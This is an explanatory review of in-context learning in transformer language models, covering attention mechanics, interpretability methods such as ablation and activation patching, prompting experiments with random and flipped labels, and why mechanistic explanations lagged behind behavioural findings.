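# In-context learning in transformers: why its mechanism was explained later than its behaviour, and what small models show about how it emerges

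## In-context learning and the parts of a transformer

In-context learning is the ability of a trained language model to pick up a task from its prompt while the model's weights, the numbers that training has set, stay unchanged. Labelling sentences is about the simplest case. A researcher gives the model a text like this one and lets it supply the next word:

```
The train was two hours late -> bar
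My sister baked us a wonderful cake -> foo
The hotel room smelled of smoke -> bar
What a lovely walk along the river -> foo
Nobody ever answered my letters ->
```

The right continuation is "bar", because complaints are labelled "bar" here and compliments are labelled "foo". Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied prompts of this form in three language models of three to four billion weights, all of which can do the task.

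Nothing in ordinary text ties "bar" to complaints, so training cannot have stored the pairing. Swapping the two labels in every line changes the right answer to "foo", although the last sentence and the weights stay the same. A fixed association between that sentence and a label could therefore be right for at most one of the two prompts. Training enables the model to classify an unanswered letter as a grievance, but the model has to get the pairing of words with moods from the prompt.

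A model can complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" without any examples, using associations stored in its weights during training. Researchers call this in-weights learning. Most real answers mix in-weights and in-context learning, which makes them hard to tell apart, so Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, built a separate test for each. Their model received eight pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a numbered label, and then a ninth picture to label. To test in-context learning, they used four examples each of two characters that were not in the training data and randomly assigned them the labels 0 and 1 for every sequence, so guessing between the two labels would be right half the time. To test in-weights learning, they asked for the usual label of a character from training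 that was not among the eight examples, which a random guess would get right about once in 1,600 tries.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, also introduced the term "in-context learning". It described training as an outer loop, in which the weights change over many texts, and in-context learning as the inner loop, in which the model adapts while processing a single text. In the paper's terms, a "few-shot" prompt contains several worked examples, typically 10 to 100, a "one-shot" prompt contains one, and a "zero-shot" prompt contains only an instruction. A footnote left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it saw in training. The foo and bar prompt shows why this is hard to settle, because it combines a new pairing of labels with a familiar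 task, sorting sentences by mood.

### Inside a transformer

These language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then reads the vector at each position in the text and adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Because layers add to the stream instead of overwriting it, later layers can still use what an early layer wrote unless another part of the model cancels it. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and its residual stream is 12,288 numbers wide. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to give each token in its vocabulary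 a probability of coming next.

Each layer contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron) and a set of attention heads. The MLP works on each position separately. In the original design, it multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, sets negative values to zero, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. Only attention heads move information between positions, so anything the model takes from the four labelled sentences above has to reach the final arrow through them. This is why research on in-context learning focuses so much on them.

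A head computes three vectors at every position by multiplying the residual stream by three learned matrices. The query q encodes what the position is to be matched with, the key k encodes what the position offers for matching, and the value v is the information it passes on. For the current position i, the head scores every position j up to and including i, turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax, and adds up the values in proportion:

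score(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / sum of exp(score(i, m)) over all positions m up to i

output(i) = sum of weight(i, j) × v(j) over all positions j up to i

Here d is the number of entries in the key vector, and dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large. Vaswani and colleagues write the calculation for all positions at once as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. They block later positions so that no prediction can use the text that follows it. Another matrix then converts the head's output into a vector that the head can add to the residual stream.

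Suppose a head at the final arrow has only three earlier labels to attend to, a "bar" that followed a complaint and two "foo"s that followed compliments, with scores of 2, 0 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1, which sum to 9.39, so the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The head's output is then roughly 0.79 parts "bar" to 0.21 parts "foo", which pushes the prediction towards "bar". If the score for "bar" were 4, its weight would rise to 0.96. If all three scores were equal, each label would get a third. Because the weights always sum to one, the head distributes its full attention among the labels even when none is a good match.

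The token "bar" in the example is the same wherever it appears, so the token alone doesn't show that a complaint came before it. Before the arrow's query can match the right label, a head in an earlier layer must copy the mood of the sentence into the residual stream at the label. The computation therefore takes several parts working in sequence, which researchers call a circuit. The best-known circuit centres on the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it.

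### Two measures with one name

Papers on in-context learning do not all measure the same thing. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two conceptions: performing particular tasks from examples, and predicting text better as more of it comes in.

Few-shot accuracy is the share of correct answers a model gives on a task after seeing a handful of worked examples in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025), for instance, used 100 prompts for each of 19 tasks, each with ten input-output pairs and one new input. A correct answer counts however the model reaches it. A model that knows French will translate well after ten examples even if it learned little from them beyond the format. Using arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" is one way to keep the model from relying on what it already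 knows. The score also depends on which tasks the researcher picks.

Token-loss difference is measured on ordinary text and needs no tasks. The loss at a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Researchers subtract the loss at the 500th token from the loss at the 50th and average the result over many texts. Olsson and colleagues introduced this measure, with the opposite sign, as the "in-context learning score". Yin and Steinhardt reversed the sign and renamed it so that people wouldn't confuse it with few-shot performance. In the models that Olsson and colleagues trained, the difference settled at about 0.4 nats, which means that the probability of the correct token is on (geometric) average about one and a half times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Every use of the earlier text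 counts towards the difference, whether the model draws on a recurring surname, the subject, the language or a repeated phrase. The measure therefore cannot isolate any one behaviour, which Olsson and colleagues accepted as a drawback.

A model can also have a large token-loss difference because its early predictions are poor. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard language model of three billion weights with a "looped" one, which passes the text through the same block of layers twice and so has fewer weights. Both were trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The looped model improved more between early and late tokens, which would make it the better in-context learner by this measure alone, but its predictions were still worse than the standard model's at the end of the text. That ranking may still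 be right, since the looped model also solved more arithmetic word problems from examples, but token-loss difference doesn't distinguish good late predictions from poor early ones.

Yin and Steinhardt found that the two measures can depend on different attention heads, so a claim that some part of a model "causes in-context learning" is incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

### Kinds of evidence

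Behavioural evidence comes from varying the prompt and recording the answers. A researcher can swap the labels, reorder the examples or add more of them, even without access to the model's weights. These experiments narrow down what the model could be computing, but they don't establish how it computes it. On the foo and bar prompt, a model might compare the last sentence with each earlier one and copy the label of the closest match. Or it might form the rule that complaints are "bar" and apply it. Swapping the labels would change the answer in the same way whichever method the model used.

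Researchers gather developmental evidence by saving copies of a model as it trains, called checkpoints, and recording when a behaviour appears and when particular parts form. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), a language model first learned which tokens tend to follow which, then common longer phrases. It then formed heads that attend to the previous token, and after those, induction heads. The order can rule out explanations, because a part that forms late cannot explain a behaviour that was there earlier. Evidence is weaker when a part and a behaviour appear at the same time. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads and better use of context arrive together, but pointed out that both might follow from a third change, such as the model learning to chain its layers.

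Mechanistic evidence comes from intervening inside the model. The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a part's output to see what the model can no longer do. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with its average over many prompts, and resample ablation with its value on another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning inside the network. If accuracy falls when a head is removed, either the head mattered on those prompts or removing it did general damage. To distinguish between the two, Gao and Gao also remove equal numbers of random heads from the same layers.

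Removing a part without lowering accuracy is weaker evidence than removing one and lowering it, because other parts may compensate for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other parts made up about 70 per cent of the loss, so an important part looked less than a third as important as it was. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose that some later parts always counteract the removed part and have less to counteract once it is gone, which looks like repair. In four language models that judged statements true or false, 68 of the 81 later units they examined responded in proportion to how much of the signal was left. They also argue that zero, mean and resample ablation remove different amounts of signal, so two studies of the same head can report effects of different sizes without either being mistaken.

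Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an internal value with the value from another prompt, and it works best when the two prompts are nearly identical. Take the foo and bar prompt and make a twin in which one labelled complaint becomes a compliment of the same length. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Run the model on the first prompt and save the output of one head.
2. Run it on the twin, but overwrite that head's output with the saved one.
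3. See how far the probabilities of "foo" and "bar" move towards those of the first prompt.
4. Repeat for every other head of interest.

A head that changes the answer carries information about the sentence that differs between the prompts. The arrows, the grammar and the other examples are the same in both runs, so the comparison isolates the effect of that sentence. But it also misses any part of the model that is essential to the task and does the same job in both prompts.

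The direction of the patch also matters, because a study that patches in only one direction can miss important parts. Copying values from a prompt that works into one that fails tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether the part is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda use small logical examples to show that the two tests can give different results. If the model needs two heads at once, breaking either one ruins the answer, but restoring only one doesn't fix it. If either head is enough, restoring one fixes the answer, but breaking only one has no effect.

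Patching results can also seem to show more than they do. Gao and Gao swapped the labels in a prompt and then patched the keys and values at the label tokens in every layer, which reproduced the effect of the swap exactly. They prove that this would happen in any transformer, because the two prompts differ nowhere else, so they could learn about the model only from patches limited to some layers or heads. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) recounts a more troubling earlier finding, that a patch along a well-chosen direction can flip a model's behaviour by a route the unpatched model never uses. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) say that an intervention supports the claim that a particular edit changes a particular behaviour on the prompts tested, but does not establish that the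 edited part is *the* mechanism or that the result carries over to other prompts.

### Small models

Researchers don't control what web text contains, and a language model trained on it can have thousands of heads to search (GPT-3 has 96 in each of its 96 layers). Many researchers have therefore turned to small-model experiments, in which they train a transformer, usually with a few layers, from scratch on data whose properties they set. An early example is *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021), in which in-context learning appeared after training on a small artificial dataset. Researchers can change one property of such data, train again and attribute the difference to that property, as Chan and colleagues did with their character sequences. They can also easily repeat the run from several random starting points and save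 checkpoints throughout.

Small models are less realistic than large ones. Elhage and colleagues studied models with at most two layers and mostly no MLPs, which let them work out from the weights how one head feeds another. They left the MLPs out partly because they had made little progress in understanding them, and called the omission a major weakness. A small model may also lack a mechanism that a large one has because its training data didn't require it. Gao and Gao found in their language models a "gate", an internal signal that some label has appeared twice, which switches on the lookup of labels. They then trained a four-layer transformer with 3.4 million weights on an artificial version of the task. It learned the task in all six runs but developed no gate in any of them. Looking up the label always helped in its training data, so a gate would have been useless. When they changed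 the data so that the lookup helped only if a label had repeated, four of five runs learned the task, and all four developed a gate.

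## 2020 to 2023: what prompting experiments showed

OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's weights, so outside researchers could only vary the prompt and record the answers. Much of the early research on in-context learning used this method, even on models with public weights.

### What examples added in GPT-3

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, and tested each with no examples, one example and several examples. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, accuracy rose with size in every condition, but it rose fastest with several examples. They suggested that larger models are better at learning from context, but warned that the average is only a rough guide.

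Examples helped much more on some tasks than on others. On TriviaQA, where the models had to answer trivia questions from what was stored in their weights, the largest model scored 64.3% with no examples and 71.2% with several. Examples helped far more on an artificial task, recovering a word from a string such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". The model's accuracy rose from 8% with only an instruction to 45% with one example and 67% with a hundred. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that the model learned the task from the prompt, because such strings are unlikely to occur in web text, though they could not rule out that some did. None of the models could reverse the letters of a word, even with a hundred examples.

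Arithmetic is harder to interpret. With several examples, GPT-3 solved every two-digit addition and 80% of three-digit ones, while the next largest model, with 13 billion weights, solved only about half of the two-digit problems. A search of the training data found just 17 of 2,000 three-digit additions, so the model had not simply memorised the sums. The examples are also very unlikely to have taught it to add, since a single example was enough to raise accuracy on four-digit addition from 4% to 14%. That example more likely helped the model use an ability it already had.

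### The order of the examples

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested all 24 possible orders of four labelled reviews on models with 0.1 to 175 billion weights. With some orders a model classified over 85% of new reviews correctly, and with others about 50%, the same as guessing. The standard deviation of the largest GPT-3's accuracy across orders was only 0.6 points on this task, but 7.3 points on telling subjective from objective sentences.

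No order of the examples in the prompt worked well across models. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with a GPT-2 model of 1.5 billion weights but 51.6% with a smaller GPT-2 model, and the rankings of orders for two sizes of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05. Most bad orders led the model to give nearly every review the same label. Correcting for this bias raised accuracy, but large differences between orders remained.

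Part of the effect comes from the position of the examples. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) compared prompts in which the first half of the examples had the usual labels and the second half had swapped labels with prompts in the reverse order. Both kinds contained equal numbers of usual and swapped labels, yet the models favoured whichever labelling came last.

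Newer models are still sensitive to order, though apparently less so. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models with up to 27 billion weights and GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model. Accuracy varied by a standard deviation of 2.0 points on average when they reordered the same examples, and 2.3 when they chose different ones. For GPT-5-nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples. These swings are much smaller than those Lu and colleagues saw in GPT-2, but Li and colleagues used at least eight examples per prompt instead of four. They did not test the full-size GPT-5 or Claude.

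### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found that putting random labels on the examples in a prompt lowered models' scores surprisingly little. They gave six language models 16 examples per prompt and replaced every label with one drawn at random from the task's possible labels. Across 26 datasets (only six for the two largest models), scores fell by 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

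Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted a label from a text, but by at most 2 points when Min and colleagues ran the model in reverse and compared how probable the text was after each label. They concluded that the examples help mainly by showing which labels are possible, what kind of text to expect and how the answer should look.

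In a task with two labels, about half of randomly chosen labels are still correct, so Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. In three of four comparisons, the examples kept at least 92% of their benefit. In the fourth, classification with the six-billion-weight model GPT-J, performance dropped by nearly 10%.

Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, showed how much such averages hide. On a hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy with correct labels was as much as 80 points higher than with wrong ones. To compare datasets, they fitted a straight line:

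accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (percentage of correct labels)

The slope β₁ is the number of points of accuracy lost for each percentage point of labels made wrong. In one set-up it averaged 0.309 over 17 datasets, with individual values from slightly below zero to 0.815. The datasets with slopes near zero were mostly ones on which the model barely beat guessing even with correct labels, so it had little accuracy to lose. Yoo and colleagues also measured how much of the benefit of examples depends on correct labels:

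effect ratio = (correct-label score − random-label score) / (correct-label score − no-example score)

If a model scores 50% without examples, 80% with correct labels and 65% with random ones, the ratio is 0.5, meaning that half the improvement came from the labels being correct.

Accuracy can also miss changes in confidence, because a model that gives the right label a probability of 95% and one that gives it 60% are both scored as correct. Kossen and colleagues measured these probabilities in models of 7 to 70 billion weights. When a model could do a task at all, random labels almost always made its predictions worse, and for the largest model, Llama-2 70B, they did so on all nine tasks. The damage grew with the number of examples and the size of the model. Min and colleagues had used 16 examples and only one model above 20 billion weights, which would help explain why they saw so little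 effect.

Experiments from 2026 also suggest that the effect of labels depends on the task. *When Demonstrations Fail* reports a test of two audio-language models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal, on recordings paired with the wrong labels. Both still followed the required answer format. Their speech transcription became noticeably worse, but their emotion recognition hardly changed.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, gave models the labelled political texts most similar to the text they had to classify. Changing only the labels on those texts redirected the models' predictions. On the two tasks where the examples helped most, taking the most common label among the similar texts, without a language model, recovered 74 to 93% of the improvement. Labels are evidently very informative when the examples closely resemble the question, whereas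 Min and colleagues had picked their examples at random.

### Flipped labels

Unlike random labels, flipped labels give the model a consistent alternative to follow, because every positive review is called "negative" and every negative one "positive". In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples per label and flipped the labels on a growing share of them. They scored the answers against the true labels, so the accuracy of a model that followed the examples perfectly would fall towards 0%, while the accuracy of one that ignored them would not change.

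When Wei and colleagues flipped all the labels in the examples, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while that of small models hardly changed. The largest GPT-3 fell only to chance, as if the examples had stopped it from giving its usual answers without making it give the flipped ones. Replacing the labels with "foo" and "bar" reduced accuracy much more in small models than in large ones. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM scored at chance with 8 and 62 billion weights but well above chance with 540 billion.

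"Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently" (2023) concluded that the ability to override a label's usual meaning emerges with scale. Its comparison across model families is imperfect, because it counted GPT-3 as "small" despite its 175 billion weights, and OpenAI had not disclosed the size of text-davinci-002. The PaLM models are a cleaner comparison because they differ only in size. Further training also mattered. When the labels in the prompt were flipped, PaLM's accuracy against the correct labels could fall to 31%, which shows that it was following the prompt. Versions trained to follow instructions never fell below guessing, even though they were better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". Researchers began to explain these differences by studying the models' internals only in 2024.

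Kossen and colleagues found a less sharp divide. Their models could partly learn flipped labels, often performing well above chance, but remained less certain than with the usual labels. Adding more examples eventually stopped narrowing this gap, and telling the models about the flip did not close it. The models learned neutral labels such as "A" and "B" more slowly than the usual labels but faster than flipped ones.

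More recent tests on small models have given mixed results. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), Krishna Kumar found that eight examples with flipped labels reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on film reviews from 90.4% with no examples to 47.4%, so about half its answers followed the flip. That is close to what Wei and colleagues saw in GPT-3. Krishna Kumar concludes that such models cannot flip their labels, but part of the evidence is a measure that is zero by definition, because it counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite. A single flipped example had lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 points on sentiment tasks, so accuracy may well have kept falling with more than eight. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), by contrast, every model tested learned flipped labels on tasks about understanding a given text, including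 some models with little more than a billion weights and some that were not transformers. Whether a model learns flipped labels therefore depends on the task and the number of examples as well as on its size.

### Recognising a task or learning it

Researchers read these results in roughly two ways. Either the examples help the model recognise a task that it learned in training, or they teach it a new mapping from inputs to answers. Xie and colleagues gave the recognition view a mathematical form. A model trained on coherent documents, they argued, has to infer what a document is about in order to predict how it continues. Given a prompt, it does the same and infers the hidden "concept" that the examples share:

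p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The model averages the predictions of every concept it has learned, weighting each by how well it fits the prompt. This is Bayesian inference, called "implicit" because nobody programmed the model to do it.

Suppose a model knows two concepts, usual sentiment labels and flipped ones, and starts with 90% belief in the usual ones. Suppose also that each concept assigns a probability of 0.9 to the label that fits it and 0.1 to the opposite label. One flipped example then makes the concepts equally likely (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9), and a second raises the belief in flipped labels to 90%. Random labels, half of them usual and half flipped, cancel out and leave the belief in usual labels at 90%, which is how the account explains why random labels can do so little harm.

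The Bayesian account fits the flipped labels less well. In the example above, every further flipped label should make the model more certain, but Kossen and colleagues found that certainty levelled off. Sensitivity to order is also a problem for the simplest version of the account, though not a decisive one, because the small models that Xie and colleagues trained on artificial text were sensitive to order too. Falck and colleagues tested the account more directly in 2024. According to *AutoElicit* (2024), they found that language models violate the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. Roughly, such a learner should not expect its predictions to drift in a known direction as more data arrive. The Bayesian account has nevertheless had many successors, and the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes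 one that treats in-context learning as a kind of topic modelling.

The learning view drew support from theoretical work showing that a transformer could in principle carry out gradient descent, the usual method of training, while it processes a prompt. To find out how much recognition and learning each contribute, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, first defined recognition precisely. A model that only recognises tasks makes the same prediction whether or not it knows which label belongs to which input:

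p(y | test input, {xᵢ, yᵢ}) = p(y | test input, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

They then compared three kinds of prompt on 16 classification datasets:

- "Gold" prompts had natural wording and correct labels, so the model could use both recognition and learning.
- "Random" prompts had the same wording with random labels, which left only recognition.
- "Abstract" prompts had no description of the task and used numbers, letters or symbols as labels, with a new assignment for every prompt, so the model had to learn the mapping.

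Scores on the random prompts barely changed with model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3, with 350 million weights, beat guessing by about 10 points after eight examples. Scores on the abstract prompts were mostly lower in small models but rose with model size and with more examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 did as well on the abstract prompts as on the gold ones, while the largest Llama improved but fell short. Small models therefore seem able to recognise a task, while the ability to learn one seems to come with scale.

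The separation isn't perfect. Random labels also mislead any model that learns from the pairs, so the random score may understate recognition in large models. The task behind an abstract prompt may also be familiar, as it is with "foo" and "bar", so that the model only has to learn the pairing of labels. Pan and colleagues accept that what they call learning could be an advanced form of recognition. The Bayesian account makes the two even harder to distinguish, since a model with a wide enough range of concepts could "recognise" a pairing it had never seen.

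Kossen and colleagues came closer to testing a new task. They had models identify which of two of the paper's authors had written a private message. Neither the messages nor the pairing of names with writing styles could have been in the training data, yet all but one of the models did better than guessing. The models had probably learned something during training about telling writers apart in general, but they had to learn these two writers' styles from the prompt.

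Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, followed both abilities through training and found that they compete. The stronger the competition, the worse the model was at in-context learning overall.

### Memorisation or a general procedure

By 2025 researchers had moved on to debating whether in-context learning is memorisation of training text or a symbolic algorithm, a procedure that works the same way whatever the tokens are. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) designed six tasks to test this in *Illusion or Algorithm?* and ran them mainly on Pythia, a family of open models that have 14 million to 12 billion weights and checkpoints saved throughout training. Four of the tasks use randomly chosen tokens, so the exact prompts almost certainly do not occur in the training data.

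| Task | What the model has to do | Result for the largest Pythia model |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence copying | Finish a run of random tokens that appeared earlier | 98 to 100% |
| Copying with gaps | Do the same when each run of ten tokens has different tokens inserted | 84% with five insertions, 71% with ten |
| Word position | Return the token at a fixed place in a list of four | 78% for the first place, 22% for the second, 30% for the third, 90% for the last |
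| Word content | Give the label that goes with a token in a list | 99% with no distracting tokens, 67% with ten |
| Translation | Translate a common word after seeing other pairs | Improved gradually during training |
| Counterfactual | Swap the capitals of two countries and name the one not yet mentioned | Fluctuated during training |

Every Pythia model from 410 million weights up copied sequences with at least 93% accuracy, which memorised text cannot explain. But accuracy also depended on how common the tokens were, although Olsson and colleagues had described this kind of copying as working regardless of which tokens are involved. Niu and colleagues estimated how common a token was from its number in the model's vocabulary, because the method that builds the vocabulary tends to add common tokens first. In the largest model, the correlation between this number and copying accuracy was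 −0.76, so the model made more errors on rarer tokens.

More training would probably not remove the gap between common and rare tokens. Copying was close to zero up to step 512 and first appeared at step 1,000, mostly for common tokens. Its correlation with token frequency was then about 0.95 in strength, weakened to about 0.7 by step 20,000, and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. The gap was similar in all the model sizes that could do the task. Translation instead improved slowly until late in training, and larger models did better. Whether in-context learning appears suddenly therefore depends partly on the task. Even the jump in copying may have been more gradual than it looks, because Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000.

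Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is a general ability that remains tied to the statistics of the training data, rather than memorisation or a symbolic algorithm. Their case against memorisation is stronger than their case against an algorithm. A model could apply a fully general copying procedure and still make errors on rare tokens because training had given it poor vectors for them. Such errors show that the model as a whole doesn't behave like a symbolic algorithm, but one of its parts still might.

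Niu and colleagues also split the largest model's final residual stream into 5,120 directions and measured how strongly each one, taken alone, favoured the right answer. In all six tasks, the number of strong directions rose until about step 20,000 and then declined, although accuracy followed a different course in each task. The effect of token frequency settled at the same point as this peak, and they suspect a connection. Because their method records what the directions contain without changing them, it cannot establish that the model uses those directions to produce its answers.

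## Why explanations of the mechanism came later

By 2024 researchers knew a great deal about how in-context learning responds to changes in the prompt, but much less about what produces it. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) put in-context learning first in a list of 18 open problems in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, under the heading "In-Context Learning (ICL) Is Black-Box". They wrote that several theories offered plausible explanations, but that the actual mechanism was still not well understood.

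Theories of in-context learning can be sorted into two families. One treats it as pattern-matching, such as recognising a task familiar from training. The other treats it as "mesa-optimisation", in which the trained model runs its own learning algorithm on the prompt. The pattern-matching theories explain only learning from examples, although models also learn from interactive feedback. The evidence for mesa-optimisation comes from simple artificial tasks, and even there researchers disagree about the algorithm. Some believe that transformers solve linear regression by gradient descent, while others believe they use something closer to Newton's method, which converges in fewer steps.

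### How large the gap was

*The Mystery of In-Context Learning* sorts 53 works by type, 25 of them theoretical and 28 empirical. It labels only six "mechanistic interpretability", which means working out what computation a model's parts perform. Two of those six date from before 2023, compared with nine of the empirical works. The survey uses the label rather narrowly. Its empirical group includes two papers on the internals of pretrained models, one on vectors that represent a task and one on the role of label words, which would bring the total to eight. The survey also criticizes the reliance of most conclusions on correlations, which arises because so many factors influence in-context learning at once. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) left extending such analyses to many tasks and large models as a next step.

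But Elhage and colleagues proposed the first mechanism in December 2021, 19 months after the GPT-3 paper and before most of the prompting experiments described above. They found that induction heads could explain in-context learning in transformers with two layers and no MLPs. Evidence that this or any other mechanism produces in-context learning in full language models came later. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence as strong and causal for small models without MLPs, but only medium and correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

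Three years later, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* that it was still unclear which mechanism gathers information about a task from the separate examples in a prompt. Gao and Gao gave a similar account in 2026. Researchers had identified several parts of the mechanism, but not how they fit together into one algorithm.

### Models that outsiders could not open

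OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 and began selling access to it in June through an API, a service that takes in text and sends text back (OpenAI, 2020). One reason OpenAI gave for not publishing its models was that commercial sales helped to pay for its work. Ablation and activation patching need access to the values inside a model, so nobody outside the company could apply them to GPT-3.

Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) wrote in *OPT* that restricted access had "limited researchers' ability to study how and why these large language models work". Their employer, Meta, released a family of models built to roughly match GPT-3 in size and performance, although they did somewhat worse than GPT-3 when given examples in the prompt. Two later model families also included checkpoints saved during training.

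| Models | Date | Weights per model | What outsiders could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 125 million to 175 billion | Answers through an API from June 2020 |
| OPT | May 2022 | 125 million to 175 billion | Models up to 66 billion weights; the largest on request |
| Pythia | April 2023 | 70 million to 12 billion | All models, their training data and 154 checkpoints of each |
| OLMo | February 2024 | 1 and 7 billion | All models, their training data and more than 500 checkpoints |

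Other open models came before OPT. GPT-J, with six billion weights, dates from 2021, and the non-profit group EleutherAI released a model of 20 billion weights before OPT. From 2021, outsiders could at least inspect the inside of a mid-sized model that learned from examples.

However, a finished model contains no record of how it developed, so dating a change in its behaviour requires checkpoints saved during training. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, counted the checkpoints available for the model with the fewest in each family: one each for GPT-2 and GPT-3, two for OPT, eight for BLOOM and 30 for GPT-Neo. They said researchers knew little about how training dynamics change with scale because suitable model families were lacking. Their own checkpoints showed that models with at least 2.8 billion weights began to do better on questions with common terms only after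 step 65,000, about 45% of the way through training.

Pythia and the models in *OLMo* (2024) came with tools to inspect which training data a model saw at each step. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) argues that many kinds of research need more than a model's weights, which are only the end product of a long development process. By 2026 such releases had made comparisons across model families routine. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used about 20 checkpoints from each of nine models in four families.

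The effects of closed access have lasted. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) conclude that closed models cannot support mechanistic research, and that open weights support it only sometimes, because some questions also require the data or the training code. OpenAI has since retired the original GPT-3 models, so nobody can repeat the experiments on them, including those on flipped labels and the order of examples.

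Limited access cannot be the whole explanation, because many papers still studied weak models after better open ones had appeared. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) examined 184 papers on the internals of language models. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. They suspect that engineering barriers are the reason, since just running a model of 530 billion weights takes about a terabyte of GPU memory. They offer a shared service that runs researchers' interventions on large models remotely. The count is also consistent with researchers preferring small models because they are cheaper and easier to understand.

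### Why answers alone were not enough

Even unlimited access to GPT-3's answers would not have settled how it learned from a prompt. Take the foo and bar prompt and let a single number s stand for the mood of a sentence, +1 for a complaint and −1 for a compliment. Let y be +1 for "bar" and −1 for "foo". In all four examples y equals s, and the unanswered letters have s = +1. At least three methods then lead to "bar":

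- In a lookup, the model compares the last sentence with each earlier one and copies the labels in proportion to the match. If the scores are s × sᵢ, softmax gives the two complaints 88% of the attention between them.
- In a fitted classifier, the model finds a number w such that w × s predicts the label. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, starting from w = 0 with step size η, gives w = η × Σ yᵢsᵢ = 4η. The prediction for the last sentence is positive, which means "bar".
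- In recognition, the model treats sorting by mood as a familiar task and uses the examples only to choose between the two possible pairings of labels. If each pairing gives its own label a probability of 0.9, four examples favour the right one by 9⁴, or 6,561, to 1.

Swapping the labels changes all three answers to "foo", and so does turning the last sentence into a compliment.

Confidence is more informative than the answers alone. If both pairings start out equally likely, recognition gives "bar" a probability of 0.82 after one example and almost 0.90 after four, while the lookup stays at 0.88 for any balanced set of examples. But a lookup with sharper scores or a recogniser with different starting probabilities would produce other numbers, so measuring confidence can rule out particular versions of a method more easily than every version of it.

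Two of the methods are even closer than they look. The fitted classifier's prediction for a new sentence is

w × s = η × Σ yᵢ(sᵢ × s)

so each label counts in proportion to the similarity between its sentence and the new one. This is a lookup without the softmax. No experiment can separate a one-step linear classifier from that kind of lookup, because they are the same calculation written in two ways. There is a real difference only if the model takes further steps or assembles w before it reaches the last sentence.

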